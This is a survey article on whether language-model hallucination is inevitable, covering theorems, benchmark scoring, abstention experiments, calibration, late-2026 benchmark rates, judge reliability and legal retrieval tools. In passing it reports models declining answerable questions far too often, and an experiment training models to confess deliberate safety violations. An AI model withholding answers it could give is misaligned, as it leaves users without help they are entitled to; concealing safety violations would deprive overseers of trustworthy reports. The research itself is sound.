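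This result shows that hallucinations can eventually fall to zero, though nobody can say in advance when. The algorithm achieves this by narrowing the range of strings it produces. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that, for most collections of languages, no model in a large class that includes next-word predictors can both avoid invalid strings and achieve breadth, meaning the ability to produce every valid string it has not yet seen.

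Suppose a learner sees examples of valid numbers, which are either all whole numbers, positive and negative, or all whole numbers from some lower limit upwards. The lowest example so far is −5. The learner can produce new positive numbers forever without an error. To achieve breadth, it must eventually go below −5, which would be an error if −5 is the limit. If −40 later appears as an example, the same problem arises at −41, and no number of valid examples can show whether a limit exists.

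Negative examples solve the problem. If the learner also sees numbers labeled as invalid, it can assume that there is no limit until one appears. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that such labels make validity and breadth compatible for any countable collection of languages. They suggest that post-training matters because it tells the model which outputs are wrong.

The conflict is also less severe if a learner does not have to produce the whole language. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) gives an algorithm that eventually makes no errors and still covers a positive fraction of the true language. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reports that a later algorithm guarantees one half. This is the best possible guarantee, because the learner gets no credit for strings it has already seen as examples, and these may make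 up the other half.

The theorems show that, for many kinds of language, a model cannot learn exactly which statements are valid from valid examples alone. They don't show that a reliable question-answering system must refuse many questions, because coverage doesn't require breadth. A system could answer every question correctly without ever producing most of the true sentences it could have.

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, offers a different impossibility theorem. He treats the parts of a network as bidders in an auction, each with some knowledge and competing to influence the answer. When they contest a fact that they all hold, no way of combining them can at once report their knowledge truthfully, add no unsupported confidence, keep every relevant part involved and give the best possible answer. But he defines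 hallucination as excess confidence, and says that the theorem does not prove any output false. In his analysis of the transformer, the design behind most language models, dividing the same network into different parts changes the amount of excess confidence but not the output. The theorem is about a way of accounting for what happens inside a model, and it does not support the claim that factual errors are unavoidable.

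### Tests of the bound

The training data of commercial models is rarely public, so researchers have tested the theory on models they trained themselves. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2026) first tested bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, trained on 10,000 film records listing actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts that appeared exactly once in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%.

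For calibrated models, the bound would require a hallucination rate close to 100% at the top of that range. The observed 50% is compatible with the bound only because miscalibration also rose. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied with the type of model and data, so they tested the direction of the effect and not the inequality itself.

They also fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times late in training cut hallucinations by roughly 40%, without making the model worse at recalling facts on request. This fits the theory, because they used the repetition to worsen calibration. In two GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased hallucinations, while early repetition reduced them by 8% to 10%. The journal identifies the reviewers only as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of the Georgia Institute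 of Technology. These initials and employers match those of the two people who proved the theorem.

Das and Srivastava trained similar simple models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that hallucination closely tracked innovation. But their judges decided only whether a generated text could be a review, so the test measured whether the text made sense more than whether it was true.

Uzunoglu and colleagues ran experiments closer to current practice. They fine-tuned two openly available models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, to propose chemical formulas with given properties, and varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. As that share rose, both models correctly identified more materials that had entered a public database after the training data was collected. They also tested gpt-oss-20b on materials that came from the same version of the database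 but were missing from the training set. In that test, correct new formulas and hallucinations both became more common as the share rose. Training on more once-seen facts seems to make a model go beyond its data more often, both correctly and incorrectly.

These experiments support the idea that rare facts and hallucinations go together. None of them measures the floor for a large commercial model.

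### What the bounds leave out

The bounds proved by Kalai and Vempala and by Kalai and colleagues apply to base models answering questions from memory. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must add unsupported claims when it summarises or translates a document, since a system that can check its output against the document can filter those claims out. The argument from rare facts therefore does not explain why a model misreports a package insert included in its input.

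Post-training can bring a model's error rate below the floor by changing the model's calibration. Suppose, in the birthday example, that the source text always gives the date but the model always replies "I don't know". All of the model's output is then above the threshold and none of the source text is, so *δ* equals 1. The bound falls below zero, and the model makes no errors. Kalai and colleagues write that aligned models, meaning those that have had post-training, "should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". Both groups think that developers can reduce hallucination and that it is not inevitable in language models.

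"Poorly calibrated" here means only that the model no longer produces statements at the rate they occur in real text. Such a model could still be calibrated in the everyday sense, with nine out of ten answers correct when its stated confidence is 90%. A developer who wants a reliable assistant has no reason to preserve the first kind of calibration, and the theorems do not rule out training a model to abstain whenever it lacks the answer.

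## The case that models guess because they are rewarded for guessing

Developers can train a model to answer "I don't know", yet chatbots still make up birthdays after post-training. Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang put much of the blame on benchmarks, the sets of questions that developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks score "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so a model that guesses when unsure outscores an equally knowledgeable model that answers "I don't know".

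Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucination is inevitable. The 2025 version of their paper has a paragraph headed "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models". The reason, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, is that "language models can abstain when uncertain". In a December 2025 talk presenting their argument, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

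Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in written exams. Students learn outside school that making things up has bad consequences, but developers mostly judge models by exam-like benchmarks. They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply, such as "I don't know", may earn 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer containing hallucinations earns 5 or 6. These scores affect how models behave because developers use them to choose data, architectures and algorithms.

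### How the press read the paper

Many readers learned the opposite from the news. Swain (2025) reported in the Computerworld article *OpenAI admits AI hallucinations are mathematically inevitable, not just engineering flaws* that language models will always hallucinate and that better engineering cannot solve the problem. Ha (2025) described hallucination in the TechCrunch article *Are bad incentives to blame for AI hallucinations?* as a challenge that "will never be completely eliminated". IIT Library's research guide for students, *hallucinations are inherent to ai*, then stated that "LLM hallucinations are inevitable", citing both the paper and Computerworld. The guide also advises students to check facts, which is still sound advice.

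The misreading starts from a real theorem about the minimum error rate for calibrated base models. Swain quotes it as "the generative error rate is at least twice the IIV misclassification rate", leaving out the terms the theorem subtracts. One of those terms is miscalibration, which post-training can increase until no minimum is left. Swain also says hallucination is inevitable partly because no computer can solve some problems in a reasonable time, such as breaking a strong code. But in the paper, "I don't know" is a valid answer to a request to decrypt a message.

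A model can have less than 100% accuracy and still make no errors, because it can abstain. Kalai and colleagues say in OpenAI's summary that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some real questions have no answer that anyone could find. But if a model answers 90 questions out of 100 correctly and abstains on the other ten, its accuracy is 90% and its error rate is zero.

### Why guessing wins, and what a penalty changes

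Suppose a model's best answer to a question has probability *p* of being right. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, so the expected score is *p* for answering and zero for abstaining. Answering is better whenever *p* is above zero, even if it is only 1/365, as when guessing a stranger's birthday. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* points out that a blind guess on a four-option multiple-choice question earns a quarter of a point on average.

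Suppose two models can reliably answer the same 600 of 1,000 such questions and can only guess at the other 400. The first abstains on those 400, scoring 60% with no errors. The second guesses and gets about 100 right, scoring about 70% with about 300 errors. A leaderboard that reports only accuracy ranks the second model higher.

A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs *L* points and abstaining still earns zero, the expected score for answering is

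*p* − *L*(1 − *p*).

This is above zero when *p*(1 + *L*) > *L*, so the model should answer only if

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

The table gives the threshold for several penalties, with the expected score for answering at three levels of confidence. A negative score means the model should abstain.

| Penalty *L* | Answer only above | *p* = 0.60 | *p* = 0.80 | *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
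| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The confidence threshold for answering rises quickly at first and then slowly as the penalty for a wrong answer grows. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) includes prompts that take off 100 points for a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem, which puts the threshold at 100/101, or about 99%.

A tester can get the same effect by rewarding abstention instead of penalising errors. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points and a wrong answer earns nothing, answering raises the expected score only when *p* is above 0.75, the same threshold as with a penalty of 3.

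Penalising wrong answers is an old idea. C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and rejected cases in 1970, and several national exams deduct marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose that the test should also state its scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. The right penalty depends on the situation, since an invented acronym does less harm than a wrong weight limit for a lift. When the penalty is unstated, a cautious model scores better if the penalty is harsh, and one that guesses more scores better if it is mild. Stating the penalty makes a single policy best in every case, which is to answer only when the chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold. They also want open rubrics in the benchmarks that developers already care about, because a separate hallucination test has little influence when most of the others reward guessing.

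### The open-rubric experiment

Kalai and colleagues tested whether an open rubric would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. They ran 4,326 questions from SimpleQA through Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In this method, the model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, the system returns the first one. Otherwise, it abstains.

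Each cell in the table shows the model's score without the mitigation, then its score with it. With *L* = 0 the score is ordinary accuracy, and with *L* = 1 it is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

| Model | No rubric, *L* = 0 | No rubric, *L* = 1 | Open rubric, *L* = 0 | Open rubric, *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
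| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Without a rubric, the mitigation lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But it also removes many errors. The error rate is the first column minus the second. GPT-5's error rate fell from 44% to 14%, while its accuracy fell from 49% to 42%.

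With an open rubric, the mitigation improves every score. At *L* = 0, however, Kalai and colleagues used a different mitigation. Because the rubric there calls for always guessing, the model chooses the better of its two answers when they disagree, instead of abstaining. Gemini 3 Pro's rise from 0.71 to 0.73 therefore comes from having a second attempt, not from abstaining. At *L* = 1 the mitigation involves abstaining, but it helps whether or not the question states the penalty, so most of the incentive to adopt it comes from the penalty itself. Stating the penalty lets the model adjust before any mitigation, which raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22.

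The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, in all cases but one, but they adjusted too little. Without the mitigation, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. A negative score at *L* = 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right, although it had been instructed to answer only when it was more than 75% confident.

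The same group also reran OpenAI's 2025 comparison of two smaller models. Without a rubric, GPT-5-mini again made far fewer errors than the older o4-mini (20.8% against 76.8%) and gave slightly fewer right answers (16.0% against 20.6%). When a one-line instruction in the question told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate than o4-mini (21.8% against 20.2%), but its error rate rose to 76.7%. The newer model's low error rate therefore came almost entirely from abstaining more often.

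### What users would gain and lose

Kalai and colleagues concede that people who use chatbots rarely state a penalty for wrong answers. This is a serious limitation, because a model could follow stated rules perfectly in a test and still guess when a user asks a question without stating any. Somebody has to choose a default confidence threshold for answering in those cases. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but do not specify by how much.

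With GPT-5, the mitigation removed about 30 errors per 100 questions but also lost about seven right answers. That trade is worthwhile for anyone if an error does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good (7/30 ≈ 0.23). For Gemini 3 Pro, which lost ten right answers to remove 19 errors, the threshold is about a half. A lawyer who might file a false citation is far above both thresholds. Someone who wants ideas for a quiz and will look them up anyway may be below both, and may reasonably prefer a guess to a refusal. The method also takes three calls to the model instead of one.

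The experiment did not test the central causal claim, because nobody trained a model under the new scoring. It shows which scoring rules would favour a cautious system, but not that developers would respond by building one. GPT-5-mini is also some evidence against the idea that benchmarks leave developers no choice. OpenAI released it before the paper proposed open rubrics, even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA.

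### Scoring and training in 2026

Benchmarks have changed little. *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, from September 2026, examined four standard ones, including the multiple-choice tests MMLU and HellaSwag, and found that none rewards abstention. Some developers' own reports are exceptions. Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 used a "net score" that adds one point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, which corresponds to *L* = 1.

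Stating the rule does not ensure that a model follows it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models with the wording that Kalai and colleagues proposed. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold. One version declined about 40% of the questions at some threshold and then answered them at a stricter one, which is inconsistent with the rule if its confidence stayed the same.

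Part of the problem may be that the models misjudge their chances of being right. But even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was correct, their choices barely depended on the threshold.

The extra line also made the models far too cautious. At a threshold of 50%, they answered only 7% of the questions and got 82% of those right. A filter outside the model, which Moon had calibrated on the same questions, let through answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those were right. At *L* = 1, the filter's score was nearly four times the models' score. Looking only at how often the models abstained would have missed this loss.

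These models were small, and the frontier models in the SimpleQA experiment responded more to the threshold. But other studies that Moon reviews found similar problems in larger models. In one study, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the instructions set a threshold of only 10%.

Training can do more than a prompt, at least in small trials. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) used reinforcement learning with a reward for answering "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This is the most direct support for the incentive argument, because changing the reward changed the models' behavior.

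Getting a model to abstain at the right times for any stated penalty has proved harder. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50%, but only 17% at a more lenient threshold of 30%, which it had not seen in training. At a threshold of 75%, it answered 1% of questions, but more than 90% after Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt. The same training worked better on a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, whose score at a threshold of 75% went from negative to positive, though Moon trained it only once.

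Commercial models also differ widely in how often they guess. On AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, the "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it guesses instead of abstaining. The blog Live in the Future lists 2026 rates of 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. These figures do not show whether a change in scoring caused the differences, or how many correct answers the more cautious models withheld.

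## Whether a model can tell what it knows from what it does not

A model that abstained exactly when it was about to be wrong would make no errors and withhold no correct answers. Kalai and colleagues want scoring rules that push models towards this ideal. Yona and colleagues doubt that models can get close to it, because a model's confidence is often a poor guide to which of its answers are wrong. If they are right, a model that abstains enough to avoid errors must also withhold many correct answers.

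### Calibration and discrimination

Yona and colleagues show that calibration does not imply discrimination, the ability of a confidence score to separate right answers from wrong ones. In their example, a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right and reports 60% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, since answers given with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to withhold. With a threshold of 50% it answers everything and makes 40 errors, and with a threshold of 75% it answers nothing.

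Suppose a second model also gets 60 right, but assigns 90% confidence to its answers on 50 questions and 30% to its answers on the other 50. It gets 45 of the first group right and 15 of the second, so it is calibrated too. If it withholds the 50 low-confidence answers, its errors fall from 40 to 5 and its right answers from 60 to 45.

Researchers usually measure discrimination with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. It is 1 if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and 0.5 if the scores carry no information. The first model has an AUROC of 0.5 and the second about 0.81.

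Poor calibration is much easier to fix than poor discrimination. A model that assigns 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one is badly overconfident, but its AUROC is 1, and withholding answers below 98.5% confidence removes all its errors.

### The price of removing errors

Yona and colleagues report that published AUROC values for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. One common method, semantic entropy, asks a model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and measures how much they vary. Its AUROC averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions. GPT-4o-mini scored only 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies, which contain many rare facts.

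To show the downside of these values, Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has to reduce that to 5% by declining to answer some questions.

| AUROC | Right answers lost |
|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% |
| 0.85 | About 28% |
| 0.95 or more | Under 5% |

Out of 100 questions, the model in the first row starts with 75 right answers and keeps 36. The 5% error rate appears to be a share of all the questions, because that reading closely reproduces the first two losses of right answers if the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. The model would then still give five wrong answers with its 36 right ones, so about one answer in eight would be false. Reducing errors to 5% of the answers it gives would mean losing far more right answers.

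The share of right answers a model must give up also depends on how many errors must be removed. With the same bell curves and an AUROC of 0.71, a model that starts with errors on 6% of questions could get down to 5% by giving up only about 4% of its right answers. A model that knows more can therefore meet a fixed target while giving up fewer right answers, even if it is no better at recognising its own mistakes. Yona and colleagues think that most progress on factual questions has come from encoding more facts in models, rather than from improving their ability to tell what they know from what they do not.

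They present the stronger claim, that models may never separate truths from errors perfectly, as a conjecture. They support it by noting that probes (small classifiers trained to read from a network's internal state whether a statement is true) often fail on new kinds of statement. They also cite an experiment in which developers trained models to confess to deliberate safety violations. This training did not carry over to hallucinations, which a model can hardly report if nothing in its internal state marks them as errors.

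Other researchers think that models do represent the truth internally and that better probes will find it. Yona and colleagues reply that this would have to hold for the whole range of obscure facts, which they doubt. But the AUROC values they collected come from particular methods, often applied to models that are now old, so the top of the range, 0.85, is not a proven ceiling.

### Hedging instead of abstaining

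Yona and colleagues propose that a model should answer and say how unsure it is. If a calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of a group of answers, 60% of them are right and 40% are wrong. A model that abstains to avoid the wrong answers also withholds the right ones, while a model that hedges gives all of them and marks them as uncertain.

Faithful uncertainty is the goal that the doubt expressed in an answer should match the chance that the model would contradict itself if asked again. This looks more achievable than accuracy because it concerns only the model's own behaviour, and a tester can check it by repeating the question, without knowing the right answer.

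A hedged falsehood is not a hallucination under the narrow definition, but it is still a wrong answer, so hedging does not reduce hallucinations in the broad sense. Hedges are very useful to a person deciding which of ten claims to look up first, but they are no help when a program copies the answers into a database and drops the word "possibly".

Current models also express their uncertainty poorly. They tend to sound sure even when they give conflicting answers to the same question, and post-training often makes them more overconfident than the base model was. Teaching them to hedge is difficult because a training example that says "I'm not sure" about a fact the model knows teaches it false doubt, and what the model knows changes during training. The model may also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains an obscure name.

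Even a perfectly faithful model would make what Yona and colleagues call "honest mistakes". If a model gives the same wrong birthday every time someone asks, its confident wording matches its internal state, but the answer is still false. They think only more knowledge can fix such errors.

Kim and colleagues sort a model's errors by asking the same question again with different wording, instructions and sampling settings. If any version produces the right answer, the model had the knowledge and failed to apply it. If every version produces a confident wrong answer, the model probably lacks the knowledge or can't retrieve it. About ten rewordings are enough for a fairly stable result.

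They then applied 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations to two open models. The reduction methods worked far better on the first kind of error than on the second. The detectors gave their highest scores to replies that already expressed uncertainty, which a reader could have spotted without a detector. For the persistent errors, signals from inside the network were more informative than anything in the model's output.

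### Warnings that a model does not act on

Some of those internal signals are strong enough to suggest that models answer questions they are able to decline. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using answerable questions and unanswerable ones, such as a question that depends on a document they had removed.

Just before a model writes its first word, it scores every word it might begin with. Nguyen and colleagues subtracted the highest score among words that open an abstention, such as "Unsure", from the highest score among all other words. A positive difference means the model leans towards answering. The sign of the difference matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

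This difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was positive on 27% of the unanswerable questions, with averages for individual models ranging from 11% to 41%. Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small set of components, typically about 5% of those in the network. The components that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers than those that promote abstaining, which are often too weak to reverse the decision.

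Moderately strengthening the second group reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models attempted from 30% to 20%, but it raised needless abstentions from 32% to 42%, so it only exchanged one kind of mistake for the other. When a small additional network read the same components and decided whether to answer or abstain, it was correct 81% of the time, against 69% for the models' own choices, and needless abstentions fell from 32% to 13%.

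For this kind of question, then, part of the problem is that the model has information it does not use, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to fix this by training. But Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to questions that have an answer, such as a made-up birthday, or a made-up court case when a real one exists on the point. A model that gets better at spotting a missing document may still make these errors.

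### What the rates of late 2026 measure

The most recent figures for leading models come from the AA-Omniscience benchmark. Its original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer without search or other tools and are told to answer only if they are confident. A grading model marks each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, if the correct figure for the heat content of coal coke is 24.8, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

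The hallucination rate is then

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted).

To find how many of all the questions a model got wrong, a reader has to multiply the rate by the share it did not get right:

share of all questions wrong = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy).

Claude Fable 5.2 shows how different the two numbers can be. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' results page for the current version, gives the model an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model got 12% of all questions wrong. Its hallucination rate is about 57%, which is that 12% divided by the 21% of questions it did not get right.

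In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the hallucination rate for GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Fable 5.2 holds the top three places by net score at different effort settings, and the lowest of its three scores is 64, so none of these four models can have a net score above 64. Their accuracy can therefore be at most (0.64 + rate) ÷ (1 + rate), where "rate" is the model's hallucination rate. The table assumes all the rates come from the current version of the test.

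| Model | Hallucination rate | Accuracy | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57% | 79% | 12 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | At most 77% | At least 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | At most 76% | At least 12 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | At most 68% | At least 3.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | At most 65% | At least 1.4 |

Argon's 4% therefore does not mean that 4% of its answers are wrong. It could get 4 questions in 100 wrong only if it got none right. At 60% accuracy, it would give 60 right answers and 1.6 wrong ones per 100 questions, so 2.6% of its definite answers would be wrong.

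Some reports wrongly present this number as a share of all answers, which overstates how often a model is wrong. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, writes that Carbon "hallucinates 4.2% of the time", which matches the rate that Artificial Analysis lists for the model at medium effort. The same article implies that Carbon answers at least 45% of the questions correctly, and if so, it gets at most about 2.3% of them wrong. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a rate of 88%. Under that definition, its correct and incorrect answers would add up to 142% of the total. Under the correct definition, the model got about 40% of the questions wrong.

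A model with a low rate can still give more wrong answers than right ones. The third-lowest rate on the current page, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. If such a model knew the answer to only 5 questions in 100, it would give 5 right answers and 7 or 8 wrong ones.

The rates can fall sharply from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate had dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. If the older model had only abstained more often, it would probably have lost some right answers, so the newer model seems better at telling what it knows from what it does not. But the newer model may also know more facts, which could have raised its accuracy even if caution lost it some right answers. Rates can also rise. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) reports that Google's rate went from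 4% for Argon to 11% for Carbon, which came out about a month later and scored higher overall.

To tell these explanations apart, a tester would need to know how the models would have answered the questions they declined. Suppose a model gives 50 right answers and 2 wrong ones, and abstains on 48 questions. If it would have got only 2 of those 48 right, abstaining lost it only 2 of 52 possible right answers. If it would have got 20 of them right, abstaining lost it 20 of 70, or 29%. AA-Omniscience gives it the same hallucination rate in both cases.

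### Longer conversations and repeated questions

Short factual questions are a fairly easy test of whether a model can judge its own knowledge. HalluHard, a benchmark from Swiss and German researchers, starts with 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and adds two follow-up questions to each. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases, and in about 30% when it could search the web. GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search hallucinated in 38%. In most subjects the rates rose as the conversation went on, partly because the models built on their own earlier mistakes. These models are about a year older than Fable 5.2, so the figures are weak evidence of how often the best current systems hallucinate.

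A smaller experiment in the same work gives better evidence of whether models can tell what they know from what they don't. The researchers asked 350 short questions, some about invented things and others about real but obscure ones, such as rarely cited papers and artworks in local galleries. Models tended to abstain on the questions about invented things and hallucinate on those about obscure ones. The researchers' explanation is that training leaves a model with fragments of niche knowledge, which are enough to trigger an answer but not enough to get it right. If so, a model can more easily recognise that it knows nothing about a subject than that it knows too little, and tests built on unanswerable questions overstate how well models judge their own knowledge.

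Repeating a question exposes some errors that a single try hides. If a model gets 95 of 100 questions right on the first try but only 85 right on all ten tries, then it got ten questions right the first time and wrong at least once later. Asking again would reveal the inconsistency on those ten, but it would not expose errors that the model repeats every time.

### How far the grading can be trusted

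All these rates depend on marking answers as right or wrong, which is usually done by another model. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had a person mark 900 answers from three small open models and compared the marks with those of seven AI judges. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. A second person marked 300 of the answers and agreed with the first at 0.81.

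GPT-5.4's agreement with a human annotator depended heavily on its instructions. The annotator found hallucinations in 51% of one model's answers. GPT-5.4 found them in 99% when its prompt told it to look for support in the short reference answer, and its agreement with the annotator was 0.02. When the prompt told it to flag only contradictions and false claims, it found them in 59% of the same answers, and agreement rose to 0.62. Under the first prompt, true details counted as hallucinations if the reference answer left them out. Claude Opus 4.7's results barely changed between the two prompts, so a tester has to check whether a particular judge has this problem, even if it is a strong one.

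AA-Omniscience is less exposed to it because its questions call for short, exact answers. Jackson and colleagues also chose the grading model that agreed with human graders best among those they tried. But mistakes in the reference answers matter more as models improve. The Decoder gives an estimated error rate of about 3% for SimpleQA, on which GPT-5 Thinking with web search already scores 95.1%. If AA-Omniscience had a similar flaw, it would be unclear whether a model marked wrong on 2% of the questions had really made those errors.

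Faulty labels also distort measurements of discrimination. Suppose a model is wrong on 25% of questions, a detector separates its right and wrong answers perfectly, and 3% of the labels are wrong at random. The detector's measured AUROC would then be only about 0.95. In Yona and colleagues' simulation, a detector with a true AUROC at that level allows abstention with almost no loss of correct answers, so a tester using these labels could not tell an excellent detector from a perfect one. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that detectors can also look better than they are if a benchmark counts "I don't know" as a hallucination and credits them for finding it.

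### A result that would settle it

To decide between the two sides, a tester would make a current leading model answer every question in a large set about obscure facts, record its confidence in each answer, and have people independently check the reference answers. The tester would then raise the confidence threshold for accepting an answer in steps, and plot how many right answers the model loses for each error it avoids. Yona and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve, because a single pair of numbers may show only that a developer has made the model more cautious.

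If the model could abstain enough to bring its error rate low enough for its users while keeping, say, 95% of its right answers, and could do so in fields its developers had not tuned it for, better incentives could achieve most of the reduction in hallucinations. If newer models knew more but still lost as many right answers for each error avoided as older models did at equal accuracy, Yona and colleagues' conjecture would look much stronger. Neither result would establish an error rate of zero, since even a test on which the model makes no errors only puts an upper limit on the rate.

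## What checks outside the model can guarantee

A system can be more reliable than the model inside it. The legal software company Casetext promised that its assistant "does not make up facts", because controls required it to answer from known, reliable sources "or not to answer at all" (quoted in Magesh et al.). This can work in principle, since a program that only copies answers from a correct database makes no errors. But every check compares two particular things and can guarantee only the result of that comparison.

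### Retrieval

A retrieval system searches a collection of documents for passages that seem relevant to a question, then gives the model the best matches along with the question. If a user asks when the US Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, the model can copy the year from a retrieved passage instead of relying on memory. But in this basic design, nothing compares the answer with the passages. The system guarantees only that the model received certain text. That text may be the wrong text, and the model may misread or ignore it.

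In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested three commercial legal research tools that use retrieval. They registered their 202 questions before running them, so the tools' results could not influence which questions they chose. The set included bar exam questions, questions on which courts disagree, questions about simple facts of cases, and 22 questions with a false premise. The researchers graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect, or if it was correct but cited a source that did not support it. They counted an answer as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no sources. A grader who had not seen the first marks agreed with them on 85% of a sample of 48 answers.

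| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | About 17% | About 45% |

GPT-4, answering without any documents, hallucinated more often than these tools, so retrieval helped. Coverage also matters here. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about the same share of questions as Lexis+ AI, but it gave far fewer complete answers, and nearly half of those were hallucinations (last column).

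The products have changed since 2024, but the errors still illustrate how retrieval fails. When the researchers asked about notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI named a real case, *Luther v. Locke*, which a different judge had decided. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the court had held. In another answer, Lexis+ AI presented a rule as good law and cited the case that had overturned it.

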